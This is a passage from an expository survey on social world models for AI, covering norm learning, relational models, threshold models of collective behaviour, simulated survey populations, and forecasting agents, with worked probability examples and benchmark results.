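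Editors echoed others less after they were elected administrators, as the theory predicts for people who gain status. Administrators still echoed others more than ordinary editors did, but they had already done so before their election, so the habit was apparently a trait of people who win such elections. The effect of status appeared only when the same people were compared over time.

Echoing identifies the more powerful of two people only slightly better than guessing, but it works across settings. A classifier trained on echoes in court data correctly classified 57.1 per cent of Wikipedia pairs, and one trained on echoes in Wikipedia data correctly classified 55.0 per cent of court pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A classifier that used every word scored 99.5 per cent within the court data, where phrases such as "Your honor" identify lawyers, but it did worse than guessing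 when trained in one setting and tested in the other.

Tests of language models need to rule out the same shortcut, because a model could identify a manager from job titles without understanding who depends on whom. DialToM covered trust but not rank, and the negotiation audit supplied the partner's rank, so neither tested whether a model could infer rank from a conversation.

### Shared rules and triangles

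None of these quantities specifies what one favour entitles someone to in return. In 1992 the anthropologist Alan Fiske proposed that people organise most relationships with four models. Suppose Ana covers a Saturday shift for her colleague Dan:

| Model | Principle | What follows from the favour |
|---|---|---|
| Communal sharing | People contribute what they can and take what they need | Dan owes her nothing in particular |
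| Authority ranking | Rank determines who decides and who defers | If Dan outranks her, he could have told her to do it |
| Equality matching | People keep things even | Dan owes her a shift |
| Market pricing | People trade at a price or rate | Dan owes her money or something of equal value |

The forecasts differ between rows even though the history is the same. Two people may use different models for different things, such as sharing food freely while keeping strict count of shifts. They may also disagree about which model applies. If Ana expects a shift in return and Dan thinks that friends don't keep count, a world model should predict her resentment and his surprise, so it has to store what each thinks the terms are and what each assumes the other thinks.

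Some predictions require at least three people. Balance theory, which the psychologist Fritz Heider introduced in the 1940s, marks each tie as positive or negative and multiplies the signs around a triangle. If Ana likes both Ben and Dan but they dislike each other, the product is negative and the theory predicts pressure to change. Ben and Dan may make up, or Ana may fall out with one of them. The theory does not say which. (Balance here concerns liking, whereas in Emerson's work it means equal dependence.)

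Dorwin Cartwright and Frank Harary showed in 1956 that if everyone in a group has a tie with everyone else and every triangle is balanced, either everyone is friends or the group is split into two camps, with friends inside each camp and enemies in the other. Real groups fit this pattern less neatly, partly because labeling a tie positive or negative leaves out how strong the feeling is and whether it is mutual. Two people who like the same person may also become rivals.

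A team of ten has 120 triangles, but they add little to what a model has to store because it can derive them all from the ties between pairs. The transition rule, however, has to use the ties together. If it updated each tie separately, it would leave out both the pressure on Ana's tie with Ben from their ties with Dan in Heider's triangle and the power that A gains in Emerson's chain when C arrives.

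### Fixed categories or learned ones?

A designer can build in concepts such as integrity or authority ranking, or let a network learn whatever patterns predict behaviour. Built-in concepts are easy to inspect and need less data, but they may fit some cultures better than others. Fiske argues that people everywhere use the same four relational models, while cultures differ in when and how they apply them. A system built on these models would still have to learn whether colleagues in a particular office repay a favour by covering a shift, with money or not at all. Emerson's definition of power is also general, because it doesn't specify what people want from each other.

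Soh and colleagues provide some evidence for combining the approaches. Their hybrid of Bayes' rule and a learned correction had the lowest error in all four comparisons, and removing the Bayesian part increased the error, possibly because there was so little data. But the participants were mostly in their twenties and recruited through advertisements online and on one university campus, so we can't tell from this study whether the same structure would work elsewhere. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest letting agents discover the types of partner for themselves instead of choosing from a list.

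Zhang and colleagues point out that work on social world models has paid too little attention to power structures and cultural dynamics. One way to test proposed categories is to fit a model in one setting and score it in another, as in the comparison of the court with Wikipedia. Both settings were in English, so a stricter test would compare different languages and societies with different ideas about rank.

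## How can an agent learn the norms of a group?

Perhaps nobody on Ana's team has written down the rule about giving notice when moving a shared folder. A newcomer, human or machine, has to learn such rules by watching what people do and how they react when someone breaks one. The strongest language models usually follow an unfamiliar rule once they know it, but they are much worse at discovering it.

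### What makes a rule a social norm

According to Cristina Bicchieri's *The Rules We Live By* (2006), people follow a social norm on two conditions. They must expect enough others to follow it (an empirical expectation), and they must believe that enough others think they should follow it (a normative expectation, which is a second-order belief). Ana sends a note after moving a folder because her colleagues do the same and she believes they think she should. She would stop if she found out that nobody else sent notes or that nobody cared whether she did.

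A habit depends on neither expectation, since people brush their teeth in the morning whatever their neighbours do. A convention, such as driving on the left, depends on what others do. Drivers follow it out of self-interest, so it can last even if nobody disapproves of those who break it. Following a social norm often means giving something up, such as the time it takes to write a note. Like social norms, laws are public and shared, but they are written down and carry formal penalties. Someone who breaks a social norm may face gossip, open criticism or exclusion, or no reaction.

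A norm can influence people even when nobody is seen obeying it. Bicchieri describes the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who repaired leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and expect a favour in return. They hunted alone and in secret to avoid having to share. An agent that counted only shared meals and returned favours would find few and might infer that the Ik had no norm of reciprocity.

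People can also be wrong about each other's opinions. In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately reject a norm but think the others support it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives an example from 1972, in which all the landlords interviewed said they would rent to an unmarried couple but estimated that only half of other landlords would. The same could happen with phones in meetings. If everyone in a team would allow them but thinks the others object, nobody takes one out, and everyone sees the others' restraint as evidence that they object. To predict this, a model has to store what people think separately from what they think others think.

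### The parts of a rule

In 1995 the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom proposed a "grammar of institutions" for writing down the rules of a group. A full statement has five parts:

| Part | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Whom the rule applies to | Members of the team |
| Deontic | Whether they must, must not or may | must not |
| Aim | The action or outcome | use their phones |
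| Conditions | When, where and how it applies | during meetings, |
| Or else | The penalty | or else they take the minutes next time. |

A statement with neither the deontic nor the "or else" describes a shared strategy, such as "members of the team put their phones away during meetings". Adding the deontic makes it a norm, and adding the "or else" as well makes it a rule in the strict sense. The group must have settled the penalty beforehand, so a spontaneous scolding does not count as an "or else". Crawford and Ostrom define a norm by what the statement contains, while Bicchieri defines it by the expectations that lead people to follow it.

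The grammar also shows how much a learner has to find out. Someone who sees a junior colleague scolded for using a phone while a client is speaking cannot yet tell whether the rule also covers senior staff or meetings without clients.

### Why reactions are such strong evidence

Suppose a newcomer to an office wants to know whether "no phones in meetings" is a norm there, and initially gives it a probability of 0.3. If the norm exists, each person leaves their phone alone with probability 0.95. If it doesn't, the probability is still 0.6, because many people have no reason to look at their phones anyway. Someone who uses a phone is scolded with probability 0.5 if the norm exists and 0.02 if it doesn't.

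| What the newcomer sees | Probability under the norm | Probability without it | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people leave their phones alone | 0.95⁵ = 0.77 | 0.6⁵ = 0.08 | 0.81 |
| A sixth person uses a phone | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Somebody scolds the sixth person | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| Or nobody does | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.21 |

The last two rows are alternatives that both start from 0.35. The scolding is 25 times as likely with the norm as without it, so it is as informative as seeing seven more people leave their phones alone. After the scolding, the newcomer is more confident that the norm exists than before anyone broke it.

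Obedience is even weaker evidence of a norm when people have little reason to do the forbidden thing. If people would leave their phones alone 94 per cent of the time without a norm, seeing five abstentions would raise the newcomer's belief that the norm exists only from 0.30 to 0.31. Prohibitions are therefore hard to learn by watching. Bicchieri gives the example of a rule against staring at passers-by, which visitors to a foreign country may discover only by breaking it.

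The calculation treats the five people as independent, but some of them may be copying the first. Silence is also weaker evidence if the sixth person is the boss, whom few people would scold anyway.

### Inferring rules from behaviour

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built an agent that makes this kind of inference about 68 candidate rules from others' actions alone. Their simulated world has apples to eat and a river that gradually gets dirtier, which slows the growth of new apples. One rule requires agents in the cleaner role to clean the river within 20 steps whenever it is more than 30 per cent polluted. This rule has every part of Crawford and Ostrom's grammar except the "or else", because the agents in these experiments never punish each other.

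The learner watched three experienced agents for 300 steps and assumed they planned for their own benefit within a shared set of rules. If an agent passed up an apple it could easily have eaten, the learner judged a rule against eating it to be more likely. This is inverse planning with norms as an additional hidden cause. To keep the calculation manageable, the learner updated the probability of each rule separately.

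When the experienced agents followed five rules, the learner had found 83 per cent of them on average by the end. Earlier methods that learned habits from rewards and punishments needed millions of steps. However, only 32 per cent of the rules the learner had accepted were real. Some of the false rules differed from a real one only in a threshold, and others came from coincidences. For example, the cleaners kept the river fairly clean, so no agent ever moved while it was more than 55 per cent polluted, and the learner concluded that moving at such times was forbidden.

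The learner also gave a real obligation a probability of only about 0.4. The rule required farmers to pay their cleaner in apples, but they had to chase the cleaner to do so and often failed. The learner treated the missed payments as evidence that the rule did not exist. A complaint from an unpaid cleaner would have shown that the rule was real.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also simulated populations of six agents in which newcomers who didn't know the rules replaced agents that died. A prohibition on eating too many apples persisted even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Obligations did not reliably persist even when agents lived for 600 steps, partly because each obligation applied to a single role and newcomers had few agents to learn it from. In another experiment, three agents that started without norms came to share some by watching one another and trying out rules. Many of these rules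 had no useful function.

These agents have only half of what Bicchieri's definition of a social norm requires. They expect others to follow the rules, but have no beliefs about what others think they should do. They comply because their designers built in a penalty for breaking rules. They could learn that nobody uses a phone, but could not represent a team whose members each mistakenly believe that the others object to phones.

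### Learning from punishment

The agents in Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues' *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021) learn norms from what the group punishes. Each agent trains a classifier to predict whether the group would punish another agent's recent behaviour. All agents can see every punishment, as if word had spread through gossip. They receive a bonus for punishing behaviour that their classifier expects the group to disapprove of, and a penalty twice as large for punishing anything else.

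In one of the two games, agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Berries grow faster when one colour dominates. Half of the agents prefer to eat red berries and half prefer green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. Over 20 training runs, groups with the classifier planted the dominant colour at more than half of the sites on average, and they earned more than groups without it, even after subtracting what they lost by being punished. They punished about as often as the other groups, so the improvement came from punishing more consistently.

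Some groups settled on blue, which was no agent's favourite colour. If agents happen to plant blue early on and punish those who do not plant, their classifiers learn to label blue as approved, which reinforces the pattern. The outcome resembles pluralistic ignorance, except that the agents hold no beliefs about what the others privately prefer.

The researchers had to stop the classifiers from learning after 50 million steps. When they let the classifiers continue in the second game, in which agents have to agree on one of two kinds of pollution to clean up, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell. This may be because once agents stop doing something, the classifier gets no new examples of it and may forget that the group disapproves. Freezing the classifier avoids this problem but also prevents it from learning any change in the group's norms. Agents that learned only from punishments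 they witnessed did better than agents with no classifier, but not as well as agents that saw every punishment.

Pointless rules can make enforcement easier to learn. In Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), agents had trouble learning to avoid a poisonous berry because it harmed them only after a delay. They learned faster when eating it was taboo and other agents punished those who did. Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, helped agents learn to punish violations and obey the rules, and improved results in the middle stages of training. The published version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), attributes the benefit to the extra practice in enforcement. The researchers chose which berries were taboo, so the study concerns how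 agents learn to enforce a rule and provides little evidence about how they would discover one.

### Conventions and complaints among AI agents

Groups of language models can form conventions without a designer choosing them. In a 2025 study by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, populations of 24 to 200 agents repeatedly met in random pairs, and each agent picked a name from a list. Both agents gained points if their names matched and lost points if they did not. Agents remembered only their own last few meetings, but populations still settled on a single name. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that a population could favour particular names even when its individual members appeared unbiased, and that a committed minority could overturn an established choice. The shared names are conventions in Bicchieri's sense, because an agent gains by matching its partner whether or not anyone disapproves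 of a mismatch.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in early 2026, offers less controlled evidence. *MoltNet* (2026) found that most of its communities had recognisable patterns of posting. When posts about a protocol called mbc-20 appeared where they did not fit, agents explicitly objected. They did so in 90 communities, 60 of which had not been invaded by such posts. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) measures how agents respond to posts that tell them to take an action that may be risky.

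The objections look more like the enforcement of a social norm than anything in the naming experiment. But the underlying models learned from human writing, which includes complaints about off-topic posts, so the agents may have learned this behaviour in training rather than developed the norm in their communities. A stronger test would be to give agents an unfamiliar rule and check whether objections make violations less common.

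*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that most research cannot detect norms that models create themselves, because researchers design how norms spread, build human-like reasoning about norms into the agents, or test the agents only for human abilities. Researchers who build agents know how the agents handle norms, but the mechanism in language models, as in animals, may be unknown and may differ from the human one.

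### Can a language model discover a hidden rule?

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests norm learning with 50 arbitrary rules that a model could not have learned from its training data. The model controls a newcomer in a simulated café, shop or other public place with several scripted characters. Twelve rules restrict where characters may go, 11 govern how or when they move, 16 concern queues and 11 concern shared resources such as seats. The simulation allows every violation but marks the offender with a red X for one step.

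The newcomer has 200 steps to explore and write down what it thinks the rule is. It must then complete two errands, such as ordering at the counter and leaving, without breaking the rule. The shortest route always breaks it. The table shows results in places with a familiar layout.

| Newcomer | Completed both errands without a violation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
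| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% |

The errands were easy: Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7 per cent of them when violations were ignored. The difference between 44.0 and 90.7 per cent therefore mostly reflects the difficulty of finding the rule. People reached 88.0 per cent, but about four people attempted each of 25 rules and this figure uses only the best performance on each. It shows that people can learn the rules, but does not measure how well a typical person does.

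The models' beliefs improved most after they broke the rule themselves, less after they saw somebody else punished, and hardly at all after they saw others behave acceptably. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that it must not come within six squares of characters from another group. It saw other characters do so 173 times without punishment, but kept the belief until it received a red X for one of its own moves. Because NormGym marks every violation, a single unpunished move ruled the belief out. Even if scolding were as unreliable as in the phone example, two unpunished violations would reduce a belief of 0.81 to below 0.02.

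Training did little to fix this. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on some of the rules and tested it on different rules of the same type. Its success rate rose from zero to 13.7 per cent at best, but the model still barely revised its beliefs after watching others.

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a newcomer can learn a group's rules for writing messages. The newcomer answers exam questions and can improve its answers by discussing them with two other agents, but they reply "No response" unless it follows their rule. The 48 rules include writing more than 400 words and replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". Newcomers that only remembered past discussions mostly failed to learn the rule, even when they ran on a frontier model. Adding a component that edited each message to fit the group's rules helped considerably, although the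 results varied widely with the type of rule.

Wynn and colleagues then gave individual members of the group harmless quirks, such as writing in lower case. Newcomers that were better at following the rule also copied more of the quirks. This can be a sensible precaution when copying does no harm and leaving out the real rule leads to exclusion. Children also copy unnecessary actions, but less often when copying has drawbacks. To test whether models also become more selective, the researchers limited messages to 200 words and introduced quirks that used up many of those words, such as starting every answer with a sonnet. The models kept copying, and with the strongest editing model, Gemma 4 31B, both exam accuracy and rule-following fell by more than half.

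NormGym reports a more favourable result. When the background characters also showed an irrelevant behaviour, GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook it for the rule and kept its perfect score on six of eight rules. But the test included only rules that the model had already solved perfectly, and a red X at the moment of a violation is much clearer than "No response" to a whole message. Feedback in real groups is often closer to "No response", since people may go quiet or stop inviting someone without ever explaining why. *Punish and Voice* reports that, in human experiments, punishment promotes cooperation when people combine it with a message about the norm.

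### Norms as patterns to complete

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) explains human norms by comparing people to language models. In this theory, a person decides how to act by completing a pattern rather than weighing pros and cons. In effect, they ask how someone like them would normally behave in these circumstances, and their answer depends on memories of what others have done and approved of.

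The theory defines a convention as behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent, and a sanction as anything that conveys approval or disapproval. A behaviour is normative if a large group of strangers has a conventional pattern of sanctioning that encourages it. Ana's team of ten is probably too small to have a norm in this sense. Bicchieri's definition would include the team's rule, as well as norms that nobody enforces.

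Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit norms, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, which people cannot state precisely. Crawford and Ostrom's grammar suits explicit norms much better than implicit ones. A system could learn an implicit norm from examples without writing it down, as Vinitsky and colleagues' classifiers do.

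A newer version, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), offers a test of whether an agent follows a convention. The researcher replaces the agent's memories of people doing one thing with memories of them doing another, and checks whether its behaviour changes to match. The paper also conjectures that newcomers will adopt a group's norms by observing its sanctions. The NormGym results count against this conjecture for current language models, which learned much less from other characters' punishments than from their own. Human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations. The conjecture may therefore describe people better than it describes the language models that the theory compares them to.

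The theory needs no separate calculation of rewards, which its designers consider an advantage over rational-choice accounts. But it can explain almost any behaviour afterwards as the completion of some pattern. To predict behaviour in advance, a modeller has to know which precedents a person will treat as relevant.

### Is knowing the norm enough to predict what people will do?

Many tests measure only whether a model knows existing norms. Social Chemistry, from 2020, uses rules of thumb for everyday situations, and NormBank, from 2023, sorts norms by social and cultural setting. CASA, a 2024 benchmark described in *Agentic Large Language Models*, tests whether web agents respect cultural and social norms while shopping online or using discussion forums. This is closer to everyday use than a quiz, but it measures how the agent behaves, not how well it predicts people's behavior.

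Leibo and colleagues give an example of how culture makes such forecasts difficult. Martha is stranded in Dallas for a night and readily calls Kim, a college friend. If she were stranded in Tokyo, she would hesitate to call Kisho, another old friend. He might find a sudden call rude, feel obliged to entertain her, or be hurt if he learned she had been in town without calling. She could not predict which reaction Kisho would have from a general statement about Japanese hospitality.

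An agent may know a group's norm and still fail to predict whether people will follow it. Bicchieri imagines a country where bribery is illegal and many people sincerely condemn it, but it is widespread and tolerated. The law and an official's private opinion are not enough to predict whether that official will take a bribe. The agent could predict better by also considering what the official expects colleagues to do and approve of, and which norm the situation brings to mind.

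To predict how a group will enforce a norm, an agent also needs to know the group's metanorms, the informal rules about how to respond to violations, such as who may scold a colleague and whether to do it in private. Metanorms vary substantially between societies, according to *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, a study of whether people learn them by watching others punish. Two offices may have the same ban on phones, but one may respond to violations with a joke and the other with a formal complaint.

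Norms also change, sometimes abruptly, as happened with smoking in public places. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that machines trained on older texts, such as children's stories, could keep following parenting norms that people have abandoned. An agent can't predict when a norm will end from its costs, since corruption can persist even when it brings a society close to collapse. The rules in NormGym and *Reading the Room* never change, so neither tests whether a model notices that a norm has weakened.

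Pluralistic ignorance would be a demanding test of such forecasts. Suppose an anonymous survey finds that most of a team would allow phones in meetings. A model that stores only the rule "members must not use phones" would have no basis for changing its prediction. A model that stores members' expectations of each other would predict little change if only the manager reads the results. If the manager reads them aloud to the whole team, it would predict that members soon start using their phones, because everyone would then know that most of the others don't mind.

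## Can a model forecast what a whole group will do?

Models can now estimate fairly well how a population will answer a familiar survey question, a task that mostly involves adding up separate answers. They do much worse when people respond to one another, as in a riot or a market. Even an almost perfect model of every member can then give a badly wrong forecast for the group.

### Two crowds that differ by one person

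In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter gives each person in a crowd a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. If the thresholds of 100 people run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would end with the first person, because nobody else would be willing to join a lone rioter.

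In general, if a share r(t) of the crowd has joined by time t, the share at the next step is

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

where F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. The riot stops growing when F(r) = r.

A forecaster could therefore know 99 thresholds exactly, miss the other by one point, and predict 100 rioters when there is only one. Other one-point errors do less damage. Changing the threshold of 60 to 61 stops the riot at 60 people, and changing it to 59 makes no difference. Average accuracy on individuals is not enough to tell which kind of error a model makes.

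Inferring norms from what most people do is just as risky. An observer who did this would conclude that one crowd has a norm of rioting and the other has a norm against it, although the two crowds are almost identical.

Real people are less rigid than this, which can make groups easier to predict. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let people act against their thresholds, with an average error rate of 3 per cent. They drew random crowds of 100 with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. With rigid thresholds, nearly everyone rioted in a quarter of the crowds, but not in the rest. With the small errors, every crowd was rioting within 25 steps, because someone eventually joined in before their threshold was met and filled each gap. Groups of ten remained hard to predict, since they had larger gaps and fewer chances for an error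 to fill them. These are simulations without human data, but they suggest that the two-crowd example overstates the problem for large groups with plenty of time.

### Building a population from language models

A threshold reduces a person to one number. Simulations with language models instead represent each person as an agent with a written profile and a memory of what it has seen and done. The agent retrieves relevant memories before acting. From time to time it also reflects, summarising its memories into broader conclusions, such as "Maria usually keeps her word", and storing those too. Agents around it can remember what it says or does.

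In 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues used this design to create a town of 25 agents. They gave one agent the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party, and the agents spread the invitations themselves. The researchers assessed whether the agents behaved believably, not whether a real town would have done the same. Believable behaviour is weak evidence of accuracy, since the negotiation transcripts also looked sensible but were full of misread preferences.

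A later study by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, compared simulated people with real ones. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. A language model then played each participant and answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. The participants took the survey themselves and repeated it two weeks later to measure how consistent their answers were. The table uses figures from a 2026 revision of the study, in which Claude Opus 5.5 played the participants. The right-hand column divides each score by the participants' own consistency.

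| Source of the answers | Answers matched | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody gives the most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Model with demographic details | 60.4% | 76% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The original version of the study reported 85 per cent for agents with interviews, and *Identity from the Outside* (2026) notes that this was a relative score of the same kind. Such scores sound more impressive than they are, because giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75 per cent. Even so, the best simulation closes about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency.

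The interviews did not help predict the participants' choices in five economic games played with real money. No version of the simulation was clearly better than guessing the average choice for everybody. The simulated people never interacted, so the study does not test how they would behave as a group.

### Polls and elections

Several recent studies compare simulated populations with real totals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measures error as the share of answers that would have to change for the simulated results to match a real survey. On questions withheld from training, its system had an error of 4.5 per cent, compared with 5.1 per cent for a statistical model based on demographics and 5.6 per cent for using the national figure for every group. The improvement over the simplest method was about one answer in 100. These questions came from families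 of surveys already included in the system's training. On new questions, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 were more accurate than the specialised system when given only a few examples.

Familiar questions seem to be much easier to predict. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, simulated respondents came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but were wrong by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. The paper's publisher, Verasight, runs surveys of people and so has an interest in this result, but the pattern would be expected if models rely partly on published polls in their training data.

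The same problem affects simulations of past elections. In *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026), GPT-4o models reconstructed the 2021 Czech election about as accurately as late opinion polls had predicted it. But the models' training data extend beyond 2021 and may include the result.

Picking the right winner is also a poor measure of accuracy, because a forecast can be far off on vote shares and still put the right candidate ahead. *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026) simulated past South Korean elections and got the winner right in all three presidential elections but in neither of the two general elections. However, its average error in vote shares was larger for the presidential elections (7.5 points) than for the general elections (4.9 points).

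### Simulated people are too alike

In Park and colleagues' study, answers from agents given only demographic details had 70 per cent of the spread of real people's answers, compared with 87 per cent for agents given interviews and surveys. The demographic agents also followed political stereotypes more closely than people do, with an average correlation between attitudes and ideology of 0.57, compared with 0.26 for the participants. Pew Research Center likewise reports that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups and understate disagreement, and that they represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones.

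Lack of variety may barely affect an average, but it can reverse a forecast for a group whose members influence one another. For a large crowd whose thresholds are normally distributed, with an average of 25 per cent and a standard deviation of 15 points, Granovetter's equation predicts that practically everyone will riot. If a simulation keeps the average but reduces the spread to 70 per cent of its true value, the equation predicts that only about 1 per cent will, because too few people in the simulated crowd are willing to start. At 87 per cent of the true spread, it again predicts that practically everyone will riot. These thresholds are invented, and their spread need not shrink in a simulation as the spread of survey answers does, but the example shows why a modest gain in variety could matter.

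A simulation can also roughly match a group's behaviour while misrepresenting the individuals in it. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used LLM agents to repeat a large experiment in which people on a network chose each round whether to cooperate with their neighbours. Llama 4 reproduced the early fall in cooperation and its later levelling off. On a regular grid, people cooperated in 36.8 per cent of rounds on average and the agents in 29.1 per cent. But the spread between individuals was 17 points for people and only 7 for the agents, and the agents responded differently to what their neighbours had just done.

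The researchers had chosen Llama 4 from nine models because its average came closest to the human data, so selection explains some of the agreement. They then replaced a fifth of the agents with ones that chose at random. The simulated curve followed the human one more closely on fixed networks, but the remaining agents still used the wrong rules. Such an error might stay hidden until the conditions changed and the rules affected the result.

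### When the agents interact

*Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model predicts each individual perfectly but the group wrongly. Two people each choose 0 or 1 at random, then choose again, trying to match. If neither sees the other's choice, both repeat their own and match half the time. If one of them is a real person who can see the other's first choice, that person copies it and they always match. If a simulated person instead picks the opposite, they never match. Each simulated individual still chooses 1 half the time, as people do, but the simulation predicts that sharing information destroys coordination.

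Zheng and colleagues tested how often simulations get such effects wrong, using 30 findings from classic social science studies. Eight models first judged directly whether a change, such as a new penalty, would raise or lower an outcome. The same models then played the participants over several rounds, with and without the change. The score is the share of effects in the right direction minus the share in the wrong direction, so guessing a direction at random would score about zero.

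The best model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.847 when it judged the effects and 0.453 when its agents produced them. In the simulations, 66 per cent of effects were in the right direction and 21 per cent were in the wrong one. The next table gives averages for all eight models.

| Field | Judging the effect | Simulating it |
|---|---|---|
| Markets, reputation and labour | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Behavioural economics | 0.84 | 0.30 |
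| Political economy | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Culture and norms | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Networks and communication | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Social psychology | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Simulations of networks did no better than chance, even though they included the connections between people that a population built from separate survey answers leaves out. Granovetter had already noted that who can see whom may matter more than what people prefer. In his first crowd, the riot would stop at one person if the person with threshold 1 could not see the window break.

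Asking the model directly is therefore better than running the simulation for anyone who only wants the direction of an effect. The direct judgements may overstate how well models forecast, though, because their training data probably covered many of these classic studies. Giving GLM-5.3's agents the model's own judgements, both correct and incorrect, raised their score only to 0.520, not a statistically significant improvement. Doubling the number of agents gave the same score. Rewording the role-play instruction produced scores from 0.220 to 0.593, so a poor prompt may explain part of the gap, but not all of it.

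Simulations also did worse when there were more steps between the change and the outcome. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that small errors build up, but tasks with many steps may be harder for other reasons.

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The researchers described the same character to GPT-5.2 in a plain format and in a more descriptive one. Against opponents with fixed strategies, switching to the more descriptive format changed the cooperation rate by an average of 27 points. When two copies of the model played each other, cooperation fell from 98.2 to 23.0 per cent, a change of 75 points. Interaction also amplified the effect for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but reduced it for DeepSeek-V3.2. Tests of single agents therefore cannot show whether interaction will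 amplify an error.

### Forecasts that people can read

A forecast can change what a group does if the group's members hear it, which is the reflexivity Chu and colleagues describe. Granovetter gives voting as an example of a threshold decision, since people may prefer a candidate whom many others already support. Voters can learn how much support each candidate has from a published poll.

In the second crowd, where only one person riots, a small change in the forecast can change the outcome if everyone reads and believes it beforehand. If the forecast is one rioter, only the person with threshold 0 acts, and the forecast is correct. If it is two, the two people with threshold 2 join as well. These three bring in the person with threshold 3, and soon all 100 are rioting. A forecast of 100 would also come true, so the forecaster decides whether there is a riot by choosing between two accurate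 forecasts.

A forecast can also prevent what it predicts, as when the police read that a riot is likely and close the square. Tests on past elections cannot detect either effect, because the voters never saw the simulated results.

### Institutions and unstated motives

Unlike a crowd, whose behaviour depends on the whole range of its members, a legislature may depend on a few people who control the timetable. An accurate simulation of Brazil's voters, for instance, would not have shown when the Chamber of Deputies would vote on a recycling and reuse bill. FutureSearch's *Claude can miss the motives of politicians* describes this case from the audit of the Claude Opus 4.6 agent's worst forecasts. The bill had been on the agenda repeatedly for over a year without a vote. The agent gave a 30 per cent chance that it would pass between 15 October and the end of 2025, and it passed on 29 October.

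FutureSearch's explanation is that the government wanted Brazil's main environmental law in place before the country hosted the upcoming UN climate summit, COP30. None of the agent's 17 searches about the bill mentioned the summit. The agent extrapolated from past delays without checking whether anyone now had a reason to end them. A better forecaster thought of the summit in advance, so the explanation is not entirely hindsight.

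The opposite mistake is to treat a public position as a plan. FutureSearch's *AI takes people at their word* describes a Nigerian lecturers' union that held a two-week warning strike and whose president said the next phase would be "total". The agent gave a 72 per cent chance of a full national strike. It gave little weight to a statement it had found from the same press conference, which said the union would meet later to decide when to begin. The union suspended the strike a week later and eventually signed an agreement.

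Other results better show how well such agents usually forecast. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), agents built on eight frontier models did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50 per cent on about a quarter of 287 questions. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who was always 75 per cent confident would do so just as often, because any forecast that leans the wrong way does worse than 50 per cent. In April 2026, according to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the best AI system on the ForecastBench leaderboard scored 67.9, against 70.9 for superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records. The comparison is approximate because the two sets of questions differed, but it suggests that missed motives are a weakness in a fairly strong forecaster.

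### Choosing the rules

A government or company often wants to know which rule would lead a group to a good outcome. Economists call this mechanism design. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, use a social world model for it. A planner sets a rule, such as a tax rate, for agents whose skills or preferences it cannot see. Their method, SWM-AP, works as follows:

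1. The planner tries out rules and records how the agents respond.
2. One network examines each complete record and infers a hidden trait for every agent.
3. The world model learns to predict the next situation and the group's total reward from the present situation, the rule and these traits.
4. Another network learns to make the same inferences from an unfinished record, since the planner must act before the episode is over.
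5. The planner practises on imagined episodes from the world model as well as real ones.

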